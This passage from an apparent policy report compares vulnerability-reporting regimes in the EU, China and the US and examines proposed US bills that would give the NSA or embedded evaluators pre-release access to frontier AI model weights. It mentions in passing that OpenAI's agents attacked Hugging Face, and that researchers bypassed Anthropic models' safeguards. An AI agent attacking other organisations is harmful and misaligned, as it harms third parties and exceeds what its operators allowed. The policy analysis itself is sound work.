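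- the company expects to have a patch or other effective remedy within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack;
- the team can tell its counterparts enough to protect themselves without sharing everything;
- the team is already acting as an intermediary in a coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

A team may also withhold reports from a counterpart that has been hacked or has inadequate security. If someone breaks into the platform, teams may stop sharing reports through it until ENISA has restored its security.

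The Commission acknowledged that a stolen report could occasionally let even people with limited skills exploit a flaw. But its exceptions only limit how far a report spreads after the first team receives it. A company cannot wait for a patch before telling that team, which may refuse a request to delay sharing the report.

The EU did less to address the fear of spying. Article 16 lets officials share details of unpatched flaws only with those who need to know, but it does not prohibit a national team from giving them to its country's intelligence service. It also allows a team to withhold the full details from ENISA if the company indicates that sharing them would harm that country's essential interests. A government might take advantage of this exception to keep a flaw for its own use, though there is no public evidence that any government has done so.

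The best safeguard in the Act may be its narrow scope. It requires companies to report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so their reports do not reveal flaws that only they knew about. A leaked report could still be very harmful, because hundreds of other attackers could learn about the flaw before a patch was ready.

### China's two-day deadline

China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator issued rules on security flaws in July 2021 that took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from a Chinese law firm, states that a company that learns of a flaw in its product must check it immediately, report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days and fix it in good time. The company must also tell users if they need to take action.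 A company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

The rules also normally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the company has dealt with it. Researchers may not share an undisclosed flaw with anyone overseas except the company that provides the product. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who told METR about an unfixed flaw in the company's product could therefore break the rules, even if the company had ignored the engineer's warnings.

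Lawyers disagree about whether the two-day deadline also covers a company's own networks. Duan and Xie list a duty to repair weaknesses in those networks but no duty to report them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that network operators must also report to the ministry within two days. If Duan and Xie are right, a Chinese company could fix the shared password problem without reporting it.

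Some of these rules have a reasonable defence, because coordinated vulnerability disclosure also discourages publication before a fix is ready. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said the rules "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure of vulnerable information" and support reports to foreign manufacturers.

But the duty to tell the state can interfere with such reports. In 2021 the technology company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source software that companies use worldwide. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report the flaw to the ministry, according to a news report cited in *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). *Dragon Tails* (2022), from the Atlantic Council, the American think tank that also published *Sleight of hand*, warned that the rules could have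 "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure".

### How reports reach China's security services

Cary and Del Rosso studied the rules, the charters of China's flaw databases and the databases' membership lists. Their evidence is strongest on who can see the reports and weakest on what member organisations do with them.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Companies must report product flaws to the industry ministry | The state now receives nearly every flaw found in China |
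| Sharing | The ministry must pass reports to the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre | These bodies often receive them before a patch exists |
| Access | CNCERT/CC's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security | The office receives flaws that companies had to report |
| Use | Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws in 2022 | Some of those flaws came from the compulsory reports |

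CNCERT/CC gives its partners information about flaws to build into security products. The partners include the Beijing office of the state security ministry's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, which Cary and Del Rosso describe as a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. They argue that organisations with ties to hacking would be negligent not to use such a valuable source.

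This is a sensible inference, but Cary and Del Rosso do not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft considered the rules a "likely" cause of the increase it saw in 2022, and they accept that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. The hackers also had other sources, including the state security ministry's own database, to which 151 companies have agreed to supply flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the minimum membership requirements that these companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. The ministry could therefore have found many useful flaws without the 2021 rules.

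There is earlier evidence that the ministry has exploited flaws it received. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. According to Lawfare, leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that i-Soon employees believed security agencies passed flaws from a hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup, to contractors. These cases involved contests and voluntary reports, so they don't show what Chinese agencies do with the compulsory reports.

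The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* points to a more direct route. A government infographic encourages companies to send flaws to a state security database as well as to the industry ministry. The article calls it "reasonable to assume" that the state security ministry has access. That wording fits the evidence, which is enough to make a foreign company cautious about sending China details of an unpatched flaw.

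### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do about flaws that government agencies have discovered or obtained and that the manufacturer may not know about. They can tell the manufacturer, so that it can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret for spying, policing or military operations. The process does not require companies to report anything.

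FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reported that the Trump administration published the charter for the government's process of deciding whether to disclose software flaws on 15 November 2017. According to the White House, an Equities Review Board governs the process and includes agencies that protect computer systems, as well as departments with wider interests, such as State and Commerce. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision a year later.

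Secret flaws can be extremely useful to a government. The Washington Times (2017) mentioned the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by exploiting several unpatched flaws. Disclosure can deprive spies of such tools, and an official quoted by FCW said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities". But while an agency keeps a flaw secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed, including citizens of the agency's own country.

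Outsiders can't easily check whether the board strikes the right balance. Federal law requires an annual report on the process to Congress's intelligence committees, according to Congress.wiki, but that report is classified. The charter also makes an exception for flaws the government obtained under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). A critic quoted in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* called this problematic because such agreements are reportedly very common. If an AI company gave the government details of flaws in other companies' software under an NDA, the board might never consider whether to warn the people who could fix them.

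### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and that former officials considered the intelligence it produced extremely valuable. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

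Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to spread automatically between computers without the patch. The Washington Times reported that WannaCry crippled computers in more than 150 countries and briefly put the UK's National Health Service out of action.

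If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, computer owners would have had years to install the patch instead of about two months. Earlier disclosure would not have prevented all the damage, since many organisations are slow to update old computers. The NSA's late warning still helped, because without it Microsoft might have had no patch ready when the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

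Even an agency as skilled as the NSA could not keep its tools secret, so a small office that receives companies' reports can hardly promise to do better. The EternalBlue case does not show that governments leak reports from companies, though, because the NSA built the tool for its own use. A ready-to-use tool is also more dangerous than a typical description of a flaw.

### Arguments for telling the government

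The most common argument for these laws is that a government can warn other people at risk. This makes sense for ordinary software because one flaw can expose millions of customers. The EU's system is clearly designed for this purpose, since national teams receive reports about products available in their countries. The European Union's *Article 17 Other provisions related to reporting* (2024) also covers cases where the public needs to know about a severe incident in order to limit the damage.

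China's experience suggests that a government can collect more reports while issuing fewer warnings. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso also learned of a foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that other people had found in its products. The reports may still help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a patch is ready, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that those companies can read them.

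The argument is much weaker for the shared password, because it opens only one company's weight store and no other company needs to change it. A warning might still help if the weakness came from storage software that several AI companies use, or if an intruder had used a method that would work at other companies. The government could then describe the software or the method to those companies without naming the one that reported it.

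Governments can also help to identify an attacker. An intelligence agency may recognise a method from earlier attacks, while the company has only its own records. The EU's rules should produce useful evidence for identifying attackers because they cover flaws that have already been exploited. OpenAI did not get this help in 2023 because it chose not to tell the FBI that it had been hacked.

This argument applies to AI companies at least as well as to ordinary software makers, since foreign governments have strong reasons to steal model weights. It is less persuasive before any sign of a break-in. Even then, an agency might know that spies were targeting the company and advise it to check whether anyone had used the password. However, Cary and Del Rosso point out that a shared database of intrusions could reveal to foreign governments which of their operations defenders had noticed.

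Another reason to require reports is that companies have an interest in keeping quiet, since admitting to a weakness may lose them customers, investors or a lawsuit. The EU and China both legally require companies to report flaws to the authorities, while the US system described by Cary and Del Rosso cannot force a company to submit one. It is too early to tell whether the EU's requirement makes companies fix flaws faster. China's industry ministry offers to help companies fix flaws in mobile apps, but Cary and Del Rosso could not establish when it provides that help.

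In the case of the shared password, this is the best of the three arguments. If managers ignore the problem, probably only the company's own staff can alert the authorities. A legal duty to report would not be enough by itself, because managers who leave the password in place might also break the reporting rule. Staff who reported the problem themselves would still need protection.

### Arguments against telling the government

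A collection of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for thieves. EternalBlue is the clearest evidence, and the Commission's rules for when a national team is hacked show that European officials consider the danger realistic. Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China's database, partly because of this risk. They also doubt that such a database would help much with defence, because companies typically patched reported flaws within about nine days in 2018 and 2019, which left little time for a government to use the information.

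Reports about AI companies' weaknesses could be stolen too, but a weakness in one company's defences becomes harmless much faster than a flaw in Windows. WannaCry could still spread two months after Microsoft released a patch because millions of computer owners each had to install it. An AI company can change an exposed password in minutes, after which a stolen report about it is almost worthless. The report would be dangerous mainly while the company had done nothing to fix the weakness, which is also when the government has most reason to know about it.

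Governments may also exploit the flaws reported to them. Chinese agencies probably exploit some of the flaws that companies report. The NSA has also exploited a flaw, though it had obtained that one itself. Nobody has shown that an EU country has misused a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, although the Act's rules make misuse possible.

When the weakness is in an AI company's own systems, the danger of reporting it depends heavily on which government receives the report. The US government has less reason than a rival to steal weights from an American company, since it can buy access or ask for it, but it might still be tempted to read users' conversations. A foreign government could have much stronger reasons to exploit the weakness. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers little protection here, because it mainly decides whether to tell the organisation that can fix the flaw, and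 the AI company already knows. A better rule would forbid the recipient from using the report for anything except getting the weakness fixed and investigating any break-in.

Critics also argue that early reports distract people from repairing the flaw. Under the EU's rules, a company must file two reports in the first three days, when its engineers may still be working out what happened. It may also have to tell other authorities, such as data protection regulators if attackers took personal information. There is no good evidence from any of the three systems of how much time this takes. The EU has limited the burden by letting companies file once for all its member countries and add details later.

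This objection has some force when a company is dealing with a complicated break-in, but very little when it has left a bad password in place for two months, because the company could change the password in less time than it would take to fill in the form.

A reporting rule for AI companies should therefore treat a break-in differently from a weakness that nobody has exploited. The company should report a theft of weights or a serious intrusion within a day or two, because the authorities may be able to identify the attacker and warn other targets. For an unexploited weakness, the company should have a short period to fix it privately, perhaps two weeks if the fix is as simple as changing a password. After that, both the company and its staff should be able to report the weakness to a designated agency.

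## The bill to give US agencies early access to AI models

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act. The bill would require AI companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most capable models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could test the models and offer advice but could not block a release. Congress has not passed the bill.

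Under the bill, the government would learn a lot about what a new model can do but little about how well the company guards it. NSA staff could study the weights for three weeks without learning that a shared password gives access to the company's own copy. The bill also does not protect an engineer who reports this weakness. The SAFE AI Act, a separate House proposal, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be more likely to hear about the problem.

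### A broader definition of vulnerability

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to "subvert, without authorization," the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples include stealing a model, corrupting its training data and getting around its safety features.

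The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, covers only security lapses that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art model. Warner's definition also covers attacks in which nobody takes the model, and the model need not be state of the art. For example, a flaw that lets attackers trick an AI agent into sending them users' files qualifies because it breaches confidentiality. A flaw that lets an intruder alter the model's weights would also qualify.

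The bill covers the shared password less clearly. The weakness must be "in an artificial intelligence system", and a company could argue that its weight store is ordinary computer storage. Elsewhere the bill refers to an AI system "or adjacent system", and the absence of those words from this definition supports the company's argument. But the definition lists model theft, and breaking into the weight store is the most direct way to steal a model. S. 1792 covers the password more clearly. It also covers theft by an insider, whom a court might not regard as a "third party" under Warner's bill.

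The uncertainty would do less harm here than in S. 1792, where the definition determines whether an employee has legal protection. In Warner's bill, the definition mainly determines which flaws government databases and reviews should cover.

### Access before release

The bill covers any model that performs, or "could be modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The process would work as follows:

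1. The company enters the model in a public registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At least 21 days before release, it gives the NSA's AI Security Center access to the weights and the other files needed to run the model.
2. The NSA can test the model. It also runs a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can check how the model would affect their systems.
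3. The NSA shares relevant guidance on security threats. The company may ignore it.
4. If a company releases a model without giving access, NIST notifies the Attorney General, who gives the company seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA see it.
5. A company that does not comply faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available.

A year of fines at the minimum rate would cost $36.5 million, less than 1 per cent of a company's income if it has $5 billion in revenue. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more. The seven-day grace period would not work for a company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download, since it could not recall the copies.

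The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that a company could release its model after 21 days even if the NSA had not finished testing. The bill also has no procedure for settling disagreements about the test results.

The duty applies only to models that a company plans to release, so a company that kept its best model for its own staff would not have to show it to the NSA, although a thief might want that model most. The test-bed also has a practical problem, because the bill requires the NSA to use, as far as practicable, computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

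### The risk board and the databases

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests that determine which models the bill covers. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, CISA and the NSA would each choose members. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need top secret clearances and have to disclose their financial interests publicly.

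The tests may take longer to develop than the bill assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Warner's board would have the same problem, and until it finished developing the tests, companies would have to judge for themselves whether a model was covered.

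The Commerce Secretary could close the board's meetings to the public when members discussed classified information, sensitive vulnerabilities or business secrets. Closing meetings about unfixed weaknesses is sensible, but outsiders would not know whether members from AI companies had argued for easier tests in closed meetings.

The board would also recommend security measures and develop ways for companies to assess the risk from employees who have access to AI systems. These methods could help catch employees who steal, but a badly designed one might also flag an engineer who contacts a regulator. The bill does not tell the board to prevent this.

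Within a year, NIST would have to set up a public database of AI security and safety incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could report to it voluntarily, but individual employees are not listed. METR might qualify as a civil society group, but this part of the bill does not override confidentiality agreements, so a company could still sue METR for breaking one. An incident must also be an "event" that materially increases a risk, so a password that nobody has misused might not count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead have a cabinet secretary designate the developers and models that its reporting rules cover.

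Warner's bill would also change two public catalogues of software flaws, NIST's National Vulnerability Database and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program, which CISA sponsors. NIST and CISA would have 180 days to start adding AI vulnerabilities. NIST would also have to plan for the growing number of flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. Anthropic's models alone have found tens of thousands of candidate flaws, so the catalogues probably need more capacity. The shared password would not belong in either catalogue, because a public entry would alert thieves.

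The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. The bill would require agencies that take part to check whether the process can handle AI vulnerabilities. It would not remove the exception for flaws that the government obtains under a nondisclosure agreement.

### Confidentiality, use and liability

The bill protects some kinds of information much better than others.

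| Information | Confidentiality | Limits on use | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that a company gives the NSA before release | No specific rule | None | None |
| Incident reports sent to NIST | Exempt from public records laws | NIST may publish an anonymised account | None |
| Threat information that companies give the government under a new sharing programme | Exempt from public records laws | None | Yes, for companies that provide AI services to the government |
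| Intelligence that the NSA gives companies under that programme | Companies may not disclose it without permission | Only for countering malicious foreign activity | Yes, if they share it as the programme allows |

The model weights are the most valuable item in the table and have the least protection. Other federal law gives them some, since officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can be prosecuted, and the bill lets the NSA restrict what researchers publish from the test-bed. But the bill does not limit how the NSA itself may use the weights, how long it may keep them or which other agencies may receive them. It does specify exactly what companies may do with the NSA's intelligence, so its drafters evidently knew how to write such a limit.

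The protection from lawsuits would be little help to the engineer. It would cover only businesses that develop or operate AI and provide those services to a federal agency, and only when they share information under the new programme. Information from an individual would stay out of public records, but the company could still dismiss that person.

### What companies already share

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already tests models under voluntary agreements. According to CPO Magazine, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) wrote that companies give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, so that its staff can see what the models are capable of. This is plausible, because testers learn little about a model's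 dangerous capabilities if it refuses dangerous requests. Versions without safeguards would also be more dangerous if they were leaked or stolen.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit models for government review. The order asks for access up to 30 days before companies release a model to "other trusted partners", as quoted in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

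In practice the review soon became hard to refuse. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had reported that the administration regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Warner's bill would therefore formally give the government less power than it already seems to exercise, but would put the rules in a public statute.

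AI companies normally report flaws in other organisations' software to whoever maintains it, and less is known about what they tell agencies about these flaws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government had a clear use for this information, since a weakness in encryption can affect almost everyone. It is unclear whether the companies told the NSA before they told the public. Neither company appears to have published a count of the flaws it passes to US agencies.

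### Evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

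Defence and finance offer precedents for this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which also proposes examiners inside AI companies, notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. AI companies, by contrast, tend to deal with outside researchers only after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

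Permanent evaluators would probably reduce the need for employees to report how models behave. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the government would have the result without an employee risking their job. The evaluators would be less likely to discover the shared password, because testing a model does not involve checking who can access the company's stored copy. The government could also assign evaluators to inspect security, but they would still depend on staff to tell them where to look.

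The evaluators might therefore make individual reports easier without making them unnecessary. An engineer could speak to a federal official on site, and the federal trade secret immunity would cover a confidential report of a suspected violation. The immunity does not clearly cover reports to METR or Apollo. The engineer would still need protection from dismissal, especially if the password broke no law. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also grow friendly with its managers, so staff should also be able to contact an office elsewhere in the government.

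Two other bills rely on private organisations for testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

A narrower Senate bill might be more likely to reveal the password sharing. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities in a model within seven days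 of recognising that they were material. A company that let staff share a password could not honestly give a precise list of who had access. An engineer who knew the list was wrong could then report a false statement to the government, and existing law covers such a report much better than one about a security lapse that broke no law.

### Objections to government custody of weights

The general risks of telling governments about flaws also apply here, and model weights add others. A company can change an exposed password, but it can't disable stolen weights, so the thief can use the model for as long as it remains useful.

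A second copy also gives thieves a second place to attack. Suppose each year a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model from its developer and a 1 per cent chance of stealing it from the NSA. If the risks are independent, the NSA's copy raises the total chance of theft to about 6 per cent. That increase may be acceptable for one model, but the NSA would hold models from every leading company, and one break-in could expose them all. The agency has already lost EternalBlue, one of its most valuable hacking tools.

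Supporters can reply that the NSA has more experience of resisting foreign spies than any AI company, and that its advice could make the developer's copy safer. The bill may not require a second copy, because it calls for "access" to the weights without expressly requiring a transfer. But King & Spalding advises developers to prepare to transfer sensitive model files securely. Congress could remove most of the risk from a second copy by letting NSA staff test the weights on the company's computers, and by requiring the agency to delete any copy it takes.

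The NSA might also want to use a model for its own spying on foreign computer networks, where finding thousands of software flaws would be valuable. If it had the weights, the agency could remove the safeguards and run the model without the company knowing what the agency was doing.

This concern applies especially to Anthropic, whose relationship with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over limits on using its Claude models for surveillance and warfare. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so Warner's bill would require Anthropic to give its weights to an agency within the department whose demands it had resisted, without any contract restricting how the agency used them.

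In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on classified networks. Supporters of the bill can argue that the government does not need to misuse a safety test to get a capable model. That argument holds only while those companies' models are as good as the one being tested. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill that forbids the NSA to use the model's weights for anything except security testing unless the company agrees.

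A government that controls when a company can sell its products also has leverage over it in other disputes. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the rules. The government had a legitimate reason to worry about the safeguards, but the episode showed that an official letter could quickly stop a company's sales.

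In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to this way of regulating, criticising the administration's opaque standards and its reliance on case-by-case decisions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Their bill's sponsor can fairly say that it gives officials less leverage than an unpublished review, because it sets a fixed 21-day period and no power to block a release. But the bill would not repeal the export rules, so a company in a dispute could face both. The SAFE AI Act draft would give officials more leverage, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

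Supporters of mandatory oversight think it is riskier to leave these decisions to the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised strong government oversight with due process and quoted Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself." In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups (2026) argued that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted mandatory independent audits, but described whistleblower protections as a further measure outside their minimum demands. For a weakness like the shared password, those protections might well be more useful than an audit.

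### The bill's prospects

Warner's bill, S. 5061, does not appear to have moved beyond introduction, the status listed in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. King & Spalding thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass it in its current form before the session ended. Warner and the Republican Thom Tillis had introduced a bill with the same official purpose in May 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), but it did not become law. The text of the new bill names only Warner.

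The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help a new version. The new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, but it is only a discussion draft. Even if it became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
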